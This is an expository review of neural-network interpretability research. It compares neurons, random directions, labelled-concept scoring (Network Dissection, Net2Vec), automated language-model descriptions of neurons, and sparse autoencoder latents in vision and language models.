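For each randomly chosen neuron or random direction, they collected the ten sentences in a corpus with the largest projections onto it. They mixed these sets with sets of ten random sentences and gave each set to two annotators, who knew the corpus but not whether they were looking at top sentences or random ones. A pattern could be any property shared by at least three of the ten sentences, such as their length or a phrase like "coat of arms".

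| | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average sentences per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) | 6.8 |
| Random directions | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) | 5.1 |

The sample is small, and Shi and colleagues point out that the paper has no confidence intervals. A rough 95 percent interval calculated from the counts runs from a 19-point advantage for neurons to a 22-point advantage for random directions. A large advantage for neurons is therefore unlikely, but the somewhat higher rate that Olah and colleagues described could still be real. The gap between either group and the random sentences is much too large to be due to chance.

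The patterns that annotators found in one corpus did not hold in others. Neuron 221's top sentences from the Quora questions ask about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. From these alone, a reader would conclude that the neuron responds to song titles, or to questions of that form. Its top sentences from the question-answering dataset begin with a date and report an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In those from the novels, characters pull things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Each set looks coherent, but a reader would not guess that all three belong to the same neuron.

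Neuron 221 was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, after grouping descriptions that meant the same thing. They found the illusion just as widespread among random directions. An informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested that it also occurs earlier in the network.

### Where the patterns come from

The four corpora occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, and a linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus with high accuracy. The sentences that most excite a given direction therefore lie in different neighborhoods in different corpora. Within each neighborhood, similar sentences lie close together, so the top ten sentences share a theme for the same reason as the school buses in the earlier cluster calculation.

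Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a concept can be laid out in the space:

- A global concept has a direction along which it becomes more common from any starting point. If mathematics is a global concept, moving along its direction brings more and more sentences about mathematics, whether one starts among novels or among encyclopedia articles.
- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but the direction has this meaning only in the region that one corpus occupies.
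- A local concept is a cluster without a direction. The neighbors of "e = mc²" may be full of numbers and symbols, although no direction leads steadily towards such sentences.

A direction is a detector in the usual sense only if it represents the same concept globally, or at least wherever the detector will be used. The ten sentences in one corpus that activate a direction most strongly can look equally convincing in all three cases.

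To look for global concepts, the researchers sorted each corpus along each neuron axis, divided it into five equal groups, and checked whether each word became steadily more or less frequent across the groups. This happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron–word pairs within single corpora, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.6 percent of pairs trended the same way in all four corpora, but the single-corpus rates would predict only about 0.06 percent if the corpora were unrelated. Some directions therefore keep part of their meaning across corpora.

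This is weaker evidence for neurons than it may seem. The words that show steady trends along the most axes are very common ones. For example, the frequency of "can" changes steadily along 120 of the 768 neuron axes. With tens of thousands of sentences, an axis can show a steady trend for a word even if it overlaps only slightly with the direction that tracks that word, and a random direction also overlaps slightly with any such direction.

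In a second test, the researchers checked whether the annotators had been describing clusters. They measured how similar each top sentence was to its ten nearest neighbors in the full space, and how similar the top sentences were to one another. If the top ten are a cluster, these two sets of similarities should overlap. The overlap score averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without one. The difference was significant across all corpora combined (p = 0.0004), but not at the 0.05 level in either Wikipedia corpus alone. The result supports the cluster explanation but does not show how many of the patterns are due to clusters.

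Unusual sentences also contributed to the illusion. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, and the 1 percent of questions that lay furthest from the others filled 48 percent of all top-ten places. An activation vector far from the rest has a large projection along many directions, so someone who inspects several neurons may be describing the same few sentences repeatedly. These outliers were only part of the cause, since the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10 percent.

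Finally, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another reported 40 patterns in 25.

### A good description is possible for almost any direction

Szegedy and colleagues' observation holds up if "interpretable" means only that people can describe the top inputs. In BERT, people could do this for random directions about as often as for neurons. But being able to describe the top inputs does not show that a random direction detects the property described, or that later layers use the direction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the general objection that highly activating examples give a correlational explanation of why a component activates, not a causal one.

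The same result undermines readings of neurons. In BERT, the chance of finding a clear pattern in the top ten sentences was 80 percent for a neuron and 82 percent for an arbitrary direction. Finding one is therefore hardly any evidence that the network has devoted the neuron to that pattern. The neuron may still detect the pattern, but readers cannot tell from those sentences whether it does or whether the pattern is an accident of the data.

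The method can also miss real structure. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of a direction that combines ten global concepts. If its top ten sentences each express a different concept, an observer sees no pattern and dismisses the direction, even though it overlaps with ten features. The lack of a shared theme among the top sentences is therefore poor evidence that a direction is meaningless.

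Top inputs therefore give little support to the claim that the whole space, more than its individual units, carries the meaning. Clustered data would produce similar-looking rows for neurons and random directions whether or not the claim is right.

### Checking a description on other data

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend working with several datasets. Each dataset should be ranked separately, because a single ranking of the combined sentences would often have shown only one corpus and hidden the conflict. For 62 percent of the comparisons between two corpora, the ranges of the top ten projections did not overlap. The problem also arises with images. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) warns that its maps of an image classifier show only activations that occur in the sampled images.

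Recent work applies this advice to sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large learned set. Each learned unit is called a latent, and a language model usually writes its description from example texts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) takes the ten highest-activating sentences for each latent and compares latents across four corpora in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. It attributes most of the variation in description scores to choices in the procedure. It compares only latents that activate in all four corpora, a sensible rule that nevertheless excludes the latents whose meaning depends most on the dataset.

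A more demanding check is to change the data so that the description and its rivals predict different activations. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues that an interpretation should predict behavior when the supposed mechanism stays in place but competing shortcuts no longer work. For neuron 221, one could write both statements about songs and questions about the meaning of poems. If the neuron is about songs, the statements should excite it and the questions should not. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses a similar test, with versions of the same sentences in different languages, scripts and wordings, along with unrelated sentences of matching length.

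Another way to test a description is to write new texts that fit it and see whether they activate the latent. Neuronpedia, a public catalog of latents, described one latent as responding to web development instructions, but in *SAEExplainer* (2026), texts written from that description did not activate it at all. Texts written from a narrower description, which named the Dart programming language and some of its typical objects, activated it strongly. Another latent was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both cases were chosen to demonstrate a new method of writing descriptions, so they can't be used to estimate how often catalog labels are wrong, but they show that a reasonable-sounding label can fail on new texts.

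### Looking at the whole range

The top inputs alone cannot show whether a description is correct or too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a neuron for pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates only on the dogs and the cat. "Pet" and "animal" both describe these three, so both get a perfect score on a test that uses only the top inputs. The other three pictures show that "animal" is wrong, because they are of animals but do not activate the neuron.

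When researchers check the whole range of activations, descriptions fit much less well than their top examples suggest. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods of describing neurons, using 100 random neurons from each of two image classifiers. Crowd workers marked which images contained the described concept, and the researchers estimated the correlation between these marks and the neuron's activation over all 50,000 validation images. The average correlation was between about 0.1 and 0.2, depending on the method. A correlation of 0.2 means that the description accounts for 4 percent of the variation in the neuron's activation.

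Part of the shortfall comes from the test, because the workers made mistakes on about 13 percent of judgments and a yes-or-no concept cannot capture every level of a neuron's activity. But the method with the highest correlation was also the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations, and the researchers say the other methods' descriptions are too specific because those methods focus on top inputs.

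The same pattern appears in language models. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) used one language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, both to describe latents in Gemma 2 9B and to predict from those descriptions where each latent was active. Descriptions written from examples across the whole range of activations scored significantly better than those written from top examples alone. More recent work routinely includes examples from across the range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the describing model up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. It tests the description on separate articles and includes harder negative examples, in which the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active.

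Inputs from the middle of the range can even suggest a different topic from those at the top, so looking only at the top can miss it. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, sorted news articles by their readings on individual coordinates of a layer's output in Llama-3.2-3B. For coordinate 1525, articles near the average reading were about microprocessors and other hardware. Articles at the upper end leaned towards business, with stories about subscription plans and a company on the Tokyo Stock Exchange.

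These are a few selected articles rather than a measured rate. Haider and colleagues also find that each news category's readings form a bell curve with its own center, and use this to assign different ranges of a coordinate to different categories. The bell shape doesn't show that these coordinates are special, because most random directions would produce it too.

### Choosing the right control

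The BERT experiment compared neurons with two controls, random sentences and random directions. Neurons scored 66 percentage points higher than random sentences, so their top inputs are more alike than chance would produce. They scored no higher than random directions, so their top inputs give no evidence that neuron axes are special. Meloux and colleagues describe the difficult false discoveries in interpretability as effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a randomized alternative. As alternatives, they suggest networks with random weights, random rotations of a layer's activations, and partly trained networks.

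*PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve differential equations, shows how a simple control can mislead. The control tests whether a direction matches a concept better than it matches the same concept with its values shuffled across positions. Every concept in the study passed easily, because shuffling destroys the smoothness that any such network's activations have. The study therefore applies a stricter test, repeating the whole analysis on five untrained networks and on networks trained for other equations, and counts a result only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of their results.

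Comparing a direction with random directions in the same trained network tests whether that direction is special. Testing whether training produced the pattern requires a control network that has learned little or nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) includes a latent from a language model whose weights, apart from the word embeddings, were random. Its top examples all contain the letters "lat", including a web address of the Los Angeles Times and the word "superlativeness". This pattern needs no learned computation beyond the embeddings, because the same piece of text enters the network each time.

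## Scoring directions against labelled concepts and human judgments

Checking whether a direction detects a concept requires labels for a whole dataset, not just a look at the few inputs that activate it most strongly. Bau and colleagues built such a check for image classifiers in 2017. By their measure, neurons match far more concepts than random directions do. Szegedy and colleagues had concluded the opposite from inspecting top images.

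### Network Dissection, step by step

The labels come from Broden, a collection of more than 60,000 images that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts, which are scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colors. Most labels mark individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Labels for scenes and textures apply to the whole image.

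Network Dissection scores each neuron by how well it marks out the pixels that belong to a concept. It can do this because a convolutional layer applies the same neurons at every position of a coarse grid over the image. AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer has 256 neurons (also called units or filters) and a 13-by-13 grid, so each image produces 169 activation vectors of 256 numbers.

1. Run every image through the network and record the activation of neuron k at every grid position.
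2. Find the threshold T_k that these activations exceed at only 0.5 percent of positions across the whole dataset.
3. Enlarge the neuron's grid of activations to the size of the labelled image, interpolating between grid points, and mark the pixels where the result exceeds T_k. Call the marked region M_k(x).
4. Compare M_k(x) with L_c(x), the region labelled as concept c, by dividing the area they share by the area that either covers:

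IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

IoU stands for intersection over union. The sums run over all images with at least one label from the same category as c.

5. Assign the neuron the concept with the highest IoU, and call the neuron a detector of that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.
6. Count how many different concepts have a detector in the layer. Bau and colleagues call this the number of unique detectors.

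The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. Suppose a concept covers 2 percent of all pixels and a neuron marks 0.5 percent. The neuron reaches an IoU of 0.04 if about a fifth of the pixels it marks lie on the concept, which is still about ten times what chance would give. Even if all of them did, its IoU would be only 0.25, because it would miss three quarters of the concept. Good detectors score far above the cut-off. Bau and colleagues show a neuron for trains in ResNet-152, a much deeper classifier, with an IoU of 0.29.

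Human raters also checked the automatic labels. For each neuron, they saw 15 images with its most active patches highlighted, and judged whether a word or phrase described most of them. This check covered only neurons that people had already found interpretable. In AlexNet's fifth layer, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37 percent of the automatic labels and 82 percent of the human-written ones.

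### Rotating the layer

If most directions detect some concept, a random rotation of the layer should change which concepts have detectors but not how many do. If training aligns concepts with neurons, the rotation should reduce that number. Bau and colleagues tested this on the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize types of places. They drew a rotation Q uniformly at random, which replaces the 256 neuron axes with 256 random directions at right angles. They then repeated the procedure on the rotated activations, Qφ(x).

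The rotated layer had 80 percent fewer unique detectors, although rotation removes no information. Bau and colleagues also rotated the axes part of the way, using fractional powers of Q, and the count fell further as the rotation grew.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study, confirmed that a network can work with the rotated layer in practice. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet and retrained the top layers from scratch, once on the original activations and once on randomly rotated ones. Accuracy was 51.9 percent with the original activations and 51.7 percent with the rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on the objects in ImageNet. The number of unique detectors fell in both networks, and it fell further in the one trained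 on places, which had more to begin with.

The 80 percent fall is in the number of distinct concepts detected, not the number of directions that detect a concept. Several directions that detect the same concept add only one to the count, so part of the fall could come from random directions that duplicate each other. They would do so if one direction held much of the layer's variance.

Other experiments by Bau and colleagues suggest that the alignment with neurons develops during training and depends on training conditions. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps, and networks that started from different random weights ended up with similar numbers of detectors. Tripling the width of the fifth layer to 768 neurons produced many more unique detectors, as one would expect if concepts had been sharing neurons for lack of space. However, widening the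 layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, added few.

Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's activations to a standard mean and spread during training, significantly reduced the number of unique detectors. The network's accuracy still rose slightly, from 50.0 to 50.5 percent. Bau and colleagues' intuition is that batch normalization makes it easy for a network to rotate its axes during training, with an effect like that of their random rotations. One reason to doubt this is that batch normalization and the ReLU that follows it both act on each neuron separately, so the neuron axes still have a special role. Another is that ResNet-152, which uses batch normalization throughout, had the most unique detectors of all the architectures compared, although its last convolutional layer is also eight times as wide as AlexNet's.

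### Why inspection gave the opposite answer

Szegedy and colleagues accepted any property that a few top-activating images shared, whereas Network Dissection requires a match with a concept from a fixed list. Network Dissection uses the top 0.5 percent of each neuron's activations, roughly 50,000 grid positions, and its intersection-over-union (IoU) score also falls when the neuron misses parts of the concept.

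A random direction can easily have top images that look consistent and still score poorly as a concept detector. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the top image patches for a rotated layer's best "head" detector looked highly consistent, but the detector's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single neuron. Clustering would explain this, since a random direction can happen to respond most strongly to a cluster of head patches and almost as strongly to many other things. Random directions are about as easy to describe from their top images as neurons are, but they are much worse detectors, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

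Zhou and colleagues point out that this scoring gives a direction no credit for detecting a concept that is missing from Broden, such as the corner of a room. A neuron for something very specific, such as the leg of a wooden stool, may also score too low on "chair" to count. These gaps affect both neurons and random directions, so they could explain the effect of rotation only if random directions were more likely than neurons to detect unlabelled concepts, which there is no obvious reason to expect.

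Both cut-offs are arbitrary. Bau and colleagues say that changing the IoU cut-off does not change how networks rank, but the 80 percent figure still depends on the cut-off chosen. The activation threshold matters more for what a label means. Zhou and colleagues describe one neuron that matches horses and another that matches paintings at the usual threshold. With a looser threshold, the best match for both is the color brown. "Detects horses" therefore describes only the neuron's strongest activations. The tight threshold also rules out very common concepts, because a neuron that marks 0.5 percent of pixels cannot reach an IoU of 0.04 for a concept that covers more than an eighth of all pixels, even if every pixel it marks is correct.

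Finally, all the rotated networks were AlexNets, a design from 2012, so the experiment does not show how much a rotation would matter in other image classifiers or in language models. The BERT study does not show this either, because it compared only the themes of top sentences.

### Combining neurons to match a concept

The rotation test shows that typical directions off the axes are poor detectors, but there could still be a few very good ones. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, searched for them by learning a weighted combination of neurons for each Broden concept. To mark the pixels of a concept, they computed

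M(x; w) = σ(Σ w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k])

Here A_k(x) is the activation of neuron k at a position, and 1[…] equals 1 if the activation exceeds the neuron's threshold and 0 otherwise. The function σ maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1, and a pixel counts as marked if that number is above 0.5. Fong and Vedaldi fitted the weights on one set of images and computed the IoU on another. They chose the best single neuron for each concept in the same way.

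Here the weights in w apply to on–off signals, so w is not strictly a direction in activation space. It is closer to one in the second task, which was to decide whether a concept appears anywhere in an image. In that task the weights apply to each neuron's average activation over the image, so w (scaled to length one) is a direction in the space of averaged activation vectors.

In AlexNet's fifth layer, the combination did at least as well as the best single neuron for 76 percent of concepts when marking pixels, and for 88 percent when classifying whole images. In the first layer, the figures were 92 and 88 percent. For some colors, it did up to four times as well. Most of the failures involved concepts with fewer than 100 training examples, where the weights overfitted, or objects that took up less than 1 percent of the image.

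Some concepts needed many more neurons than others. In the fifth layer, performance at marking a concept's pixels peaked with the 8 most heavily weighted neurons for materials and parts, 16 for objects, and 128 for colors. Concepts also shared neurons. For example, neuron 66 responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. About 15 percent of first-layer neurons were the best single match for at least 20 concepts each, while many neurons were not the best match for any.

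Fong and Vedaldi also examined images that produced weaker responses. For many images that contained a dog or a train, the best single neuron had an IoU of zero, often because it never exceeded its threshold anywhere in the image. The combinations of neurons for "dog" and "airplane" marked out sensible regions in most of the sampled images, including some that scored near the bottom of the range.

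The comparison is somewhat biased toward combinations, because a single neuron is a combination with only one nonzero weight, so a well-fitted combination can never do worse on the training images. Combinations also do better on new images, so overfitting doesn't fully explain their advantage. But the weights are fitted to people's labels, so they show that information about a concept is spread over several neurons, not that the network itself uses the combination as a unit.

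Such a search can also be done without labels. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) looks for a rotation of the whole space after which each position in an image ideally activates just one of the new axes. Bau and colleagues had used a random rotation.

### An automatic index of visual similarity

Researchers can also score top images without a list of concepts. To compare cluster directions with neurons, Klindt and colleagues used an "interpretability index", the average similarity between pairs of a direction's top five images. For most of their results, they measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in a separate trained network.

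To see whether this index reflects human judgment, Klindt and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment in which people looked at nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it least. The participants chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. Klindt and colleagues had a program make the same choices using LPIPS. In the early layers of ResNet50, another image classifier, the program predicted people's answers moderately well, with an AUC of up to 0.71 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Because it did worse in later layers, they limited their main analysis to an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

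In that layer, the cluster directions, which came from K-means, scored higher than the neurons, principal components, two other standard decompositions and a small sparse autoencoder. An index of image similarity naturally favors directions that come from clusters. When Klindt and colleagues varied the similarity measure, the advantage over neurons was largest for color and smallest for object class. The result is therefore good evidence that some directions have more uniform top images than neurons do, but weak evidence that these directions represent objects.

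In the same study, Klindt and colleagues also tested directions that nobody had selected for interpretability. For every pair of neurons in the layer, they put the two activations on the same scale, added them, and scored the sum. Most sums scored below the better of the two neurons, although a fair number scored above it. This does not by itself show that neurons are special, because a sum would fall below the better neuron in two cases out of three even if neurons and sums had scores drawn independently from the same distribution.

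They also moved step by step from one cluster center to another and scored the images closest to each point. The index dropped sharply between the centers. So even when judged only by how alike the images look, some places in the space score much higher than others.

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) also replaces the participants in the two-image task with a program, and reports that its scores correlate highly with human scores. The program can score far more neurons than people could, but its scores still depend on whether a direction's most extreme images look alike.

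### People compare neurons with chosen directions

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, compared AlexNet's neurons with the principal components of its activations. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered so that each captures as much as possible of the variance left over from the ones before it. For points spaced along each neuron axis or component, the researchers found image patches with nearby activation vectors and arranged them in order. They then showed 22 participants this arrangement next to a shuffled copy and asked which changed coherently from left to right.

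In every layer, participants did better on average with principal components than with neurons. The gap was largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers. Principal components also summarize the activations far more compactly. In the first fully connected layer, Dey and colleagues needed 42 components or 2,782 neurons to account for 80 percent of the variance.

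The difference in variance is unsurprising, since principal components capture as much variance as possible by definition. It may also have helped the participants, because the patches at the two ends of a high-variance direction can differ more, which makes the correct order easier to see. The task also does not test whether a direction has a single meaning, because a smooth change from one mixture of properties to another would look coherent too.

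Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, ran a larger study with 481 participants, using the two-image task from the earlier experiment. They started from 80 neurons in each of two classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorization to look for ten directions, with no negative entries, that could be added together to rebuild the layer's activations on those images. Of the ten, they kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Each participant saw either neurons or learned directions, and guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

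| Experiment | Network | Correct for learned directions | Correct for neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| II, with matched categories | ResNet50 | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| III, with matched categories | VGG16 | 81.5% | 77.1% |

The second and third experiments try to fix a problem with the first. If all the weakly activating images show monkeys, a participant can reject a picture of a monkey without knowing what the neuron responds to. Colin and colleagues therefore chose weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, or from closely related categories. With these images, the advantage of learned directions in ResNet50 grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points. After looking through the trials, the researchers judged that the matching had only partly solved the problem.

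The learned directions did better by a modest margin, and the neurons were far above guessing. Colin and colleagues also measured how close the learned directions lie to the neuron axes. For a direction d in a layer with p neurons, their score is

H(d) = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1),

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and ‖d‖₂ is the length. The score is 1 for a single neuron axis and 0 for a direction that weights all neurons equally. The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. For comparison, a random direction scores about 0.2 in a layer with a few hundred neurons. So the learned directions are a long way from single neurons but still closer to them than random directions are. Part of this may come from the factorization, which tends to produce directions with many entries near zero.

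Which network looks more interpretable also depends on which directions are tested. Participants did about equally well with neurons from ResNet50 and VGG16, but better with ResNet50's learned directions than with VGG16's. A ranking based on neurons alone can therefore reflect both how understandable a network's features are and how well they line up with its neurons.

However, learned directions do not make all networks equally readable. Fong and Vedaldi found that networks trained without human labels gained more from combining neurons than ordinary classifiers did, which suggests that these networks spread concepts over more neurons. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) tested sparse autoencoder features from several vision transformers. Even with these features, people found the self-supervised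 models harder to interpret than the supervised ones.

### Both comparisons can be right

A single layer can produce both results. Suppose it has 256 neurons and stores a feature along a unit-length direction with entries of 0.5 for four neurons and 0 for the rest. Each of those four neurons overlaps the feature by 0.5. A random direction typically overlaps it by only 1/√256, or about 0.06, and the best of 256 random directions usually reaches about 0.18. In this layer, Network Dissection might find a passable detector among the neurons but none after a random rotation, while a method like Net2Vec could recover the feature itself.

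The closest thing to a direct comparison of neurons, random directions and fitted combinations comes from AlexNet's fifth layer. Both Bau and colleagues and Fong and Vedaldi scored that layer by IoU on Broden, although their networks were trained differently and they summarized the scores differently. Neurons matched many more concepts than random directions did, and fitted combinations matched most concepts at least as well as the best neuron. So at least in AlexNet, if "interpretable" means that a direction detects a labelled concept, not every direction is interpretable, and neurons are not the best directions to read.

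## Directions learned from unlabelled activations

Fong and Vedaldi fitted combinations of neurons to labels, so they could only find concepts that somebody had already labelled. Other methods search the activations for directions first and describe them afterwards. Some produce millions of directions, too many for people to read, so language models usually write and check the descriptions.

### Scoring a description automatically

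Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the scoring method that most later work adapts. The model under study was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4 did both the describing and the checking. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarize the procedure, which for one neuron has four steps:

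1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and find the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show GPT-4 such texts, with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give a fresh copy of GPT-4 only the description and some test texts, and ask it to predict the activation on every token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the neuron's score.

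A score of 1 means the activations rise and fall exactly with the predictions, and a score of 0 means the description doesn't help predict the activations. The difficulty of the test depends on the texts in step 3. A neuron is inactive on most random texts, so Bills and colleagues also report a "top-and-random" score, which mixes random texts with strongly activating ones. This version is easier because even a rough description can separate a strongly activating text from a random one.

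They also defined a causal score, which replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL runs and measures how closely the model's output matches the original. This takes a lot of compute, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

OpenAI's announcement of the same title reports that the vast majority of the neuron descriptions score poorly, and scores were even lower in later layers and in larger models. Atkinson and Feucht also repeat a criticism from *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) that many of the best-scoring descriptions are extremely vague, which makes some high scores less meaningful than they seem.

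Later work mostly uses two tests from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that need less compute. In "detection", a language model is given the description and predicts which texts activate the unit. In "fuzzing", it is given texts with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the unit. Guessing scores 0.5 on both. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, object that a low score on any test of this kind can mean either that the unit has no clear meaning or that the language model described it badly.

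### Optimizing a random direction

Bills and colleagues also looked for directions that score better than neurons. They started from random directions and repeated two steps. GPT-4 described the current direction and predicted its activations, then an optimizer adjusted the direction to increase its correlation with those predictions. In layer 10, the resulting directions averaged a top-and-random score of 0.718, while the layer's neurons averaged 0.147. Only about 1.5 percent of neurons scored above 0.718.

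So some directions off the neuron axes are much easier to describe than typical neurons. This result does not support the claim that any direction can be read as a feature, because the optimizer had moved these directions away from their random starting points. Testing that claim would require their scores before optimization. The comparison also favors the directions, since the neurons were not optimized.

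A direction that scores well need not be one that the network uses. Write s(x) for the predicted activation on input x. With the predictions held fixed, the direction with the highest correlation is

v ∝ Σ⁻¹ Cov(φ(x), s(x)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is ordinary least-squares regression, which finds the best linear readout of whatever GPT-4 has described. A high score therefore shows that the described property can be read from the layer, but later layers may never read it.

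The description can even name a mixture of properties. In the network that stores French and dogs along perpendicular directions v and w, suppose each property has strength 1 when present and occurs independently in 10 percent of texts. Projections onto the direction halfway between v and w then have a correlation of 0.97 with the property "is in French or mentions a dog", so that direction would get an excellent score even if every later layer treated French and dogs separately.

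### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands or millions of directions at once, and descriptions play no part in its training. It computes the activities z of its latents from an activation vector h, and then a reconstruction ĥ from z:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Each row of W_enc is the direction onto which the activation is projected for one latent. The bias b_enc is usually negative, so a latent becomes active only when its projection is large enough. The function σ makes z sparse by setting most of its entries to zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each active latent z_i by its own direction d_i (a column of W_dec) and adds up the results. A latent's encoder and decoder directions can therefore differ, although some designs force them to be the same.

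In the standard design, σ is a ReLU and training minimizes

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i ‖d_i‖,

averaged over many activation vectors. The squared term is the reconstruction error, and the other is a penalty on the total activity of the latents. Newer designs control sparsity more directly. TopK keeps only the k most active latents for each input, BatchTopK applies a similar limit to a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

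The two-neuron example shows why the penalty can favor features over neurons. A French text at strength 5 gives the activation vector (3, 4). A latent along v can rebuild this vector with an activity of 5, while latents along the neuron axes need a total of 3 + 4 = 7. But for a French text about a dog, (7, 1), latents along v and w need a total of 10, while latents along the axes need only 8. If each property occurs independently in one text in 100, texts with just one of them are about 200 times as common as texts with both, so latents along v and w have a lower total penalty across all texts. This argument depends on features being rare, as superposition does.

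The penalty also makes latents slightly too small. To rebuild 5v with a single latent z, training minimizes (5 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 5 − λ/2 instead of 5. More importantly, the loss doesn't measure what people can understand or what later layers do. SAE training favors directions that rebuild the activations with a low penalty, and researchers have to check separately whether those directions are the network's features.

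### SAE latents, neurons and random directions

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) compared SAE latents with four other sets of directions in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a very small language model: the 512 coordinate axes, random directions, principal components, and independent components, which are directions chosen so that the data along them is as non-Gaussian as possible. The researchers scored 150 directions of each kind by the method of Bills and colleagues, with GPT-4 writing the descriptions and GPT-3.5 predicting the activations.

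The latents scored far higher than anything else in the early layers, but their advantage shrank with depth. Independent components did about as well in layer 4, and the SAE brought almost no improvement in the last layer. The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in layer 1 scored from −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for a latent that responds to the number 5 and more weakly to personal names.

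Cunningham and colleagues also found that the residual stream's coordinate axes were no more interpretable than random directions, as expected from the rotation argument for a space without an elementwise nonlinearity. The finding also suggests that the outlier coordinates, which are probably due to the Adam optimizer, do not make the axes easier to interpret.

An SAE latent may have an advantage unrelated to its direction, because it stays at zero until its input passes a threshold, whereas a principal component responds to half the space. Cunningham and colleagues therefore repeated the test after limiting principal and independent components to as many active directions per token as the SAE had. This closed only a small part of the gap. When the test texts were all random, every method scored lower, but the latents stayed ahead, especially in early layers.

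It may also matter which principal components are scored. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, an early version of the comparison, scored the first directions in each set, which for principal components are those with the most variance.

Independent components came second, which fits the idea that features produce heavy-tailed projections. But for individual directions, interpretability scores correlated only weakly with skew and kurtosis (about 0.2). The SAEs also lost information. Replacing one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 25 to 40. Results in the MLP layers were mixed because many latents never activated.

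In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on a typical token, and the SAEs' reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65 percent of the latents were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

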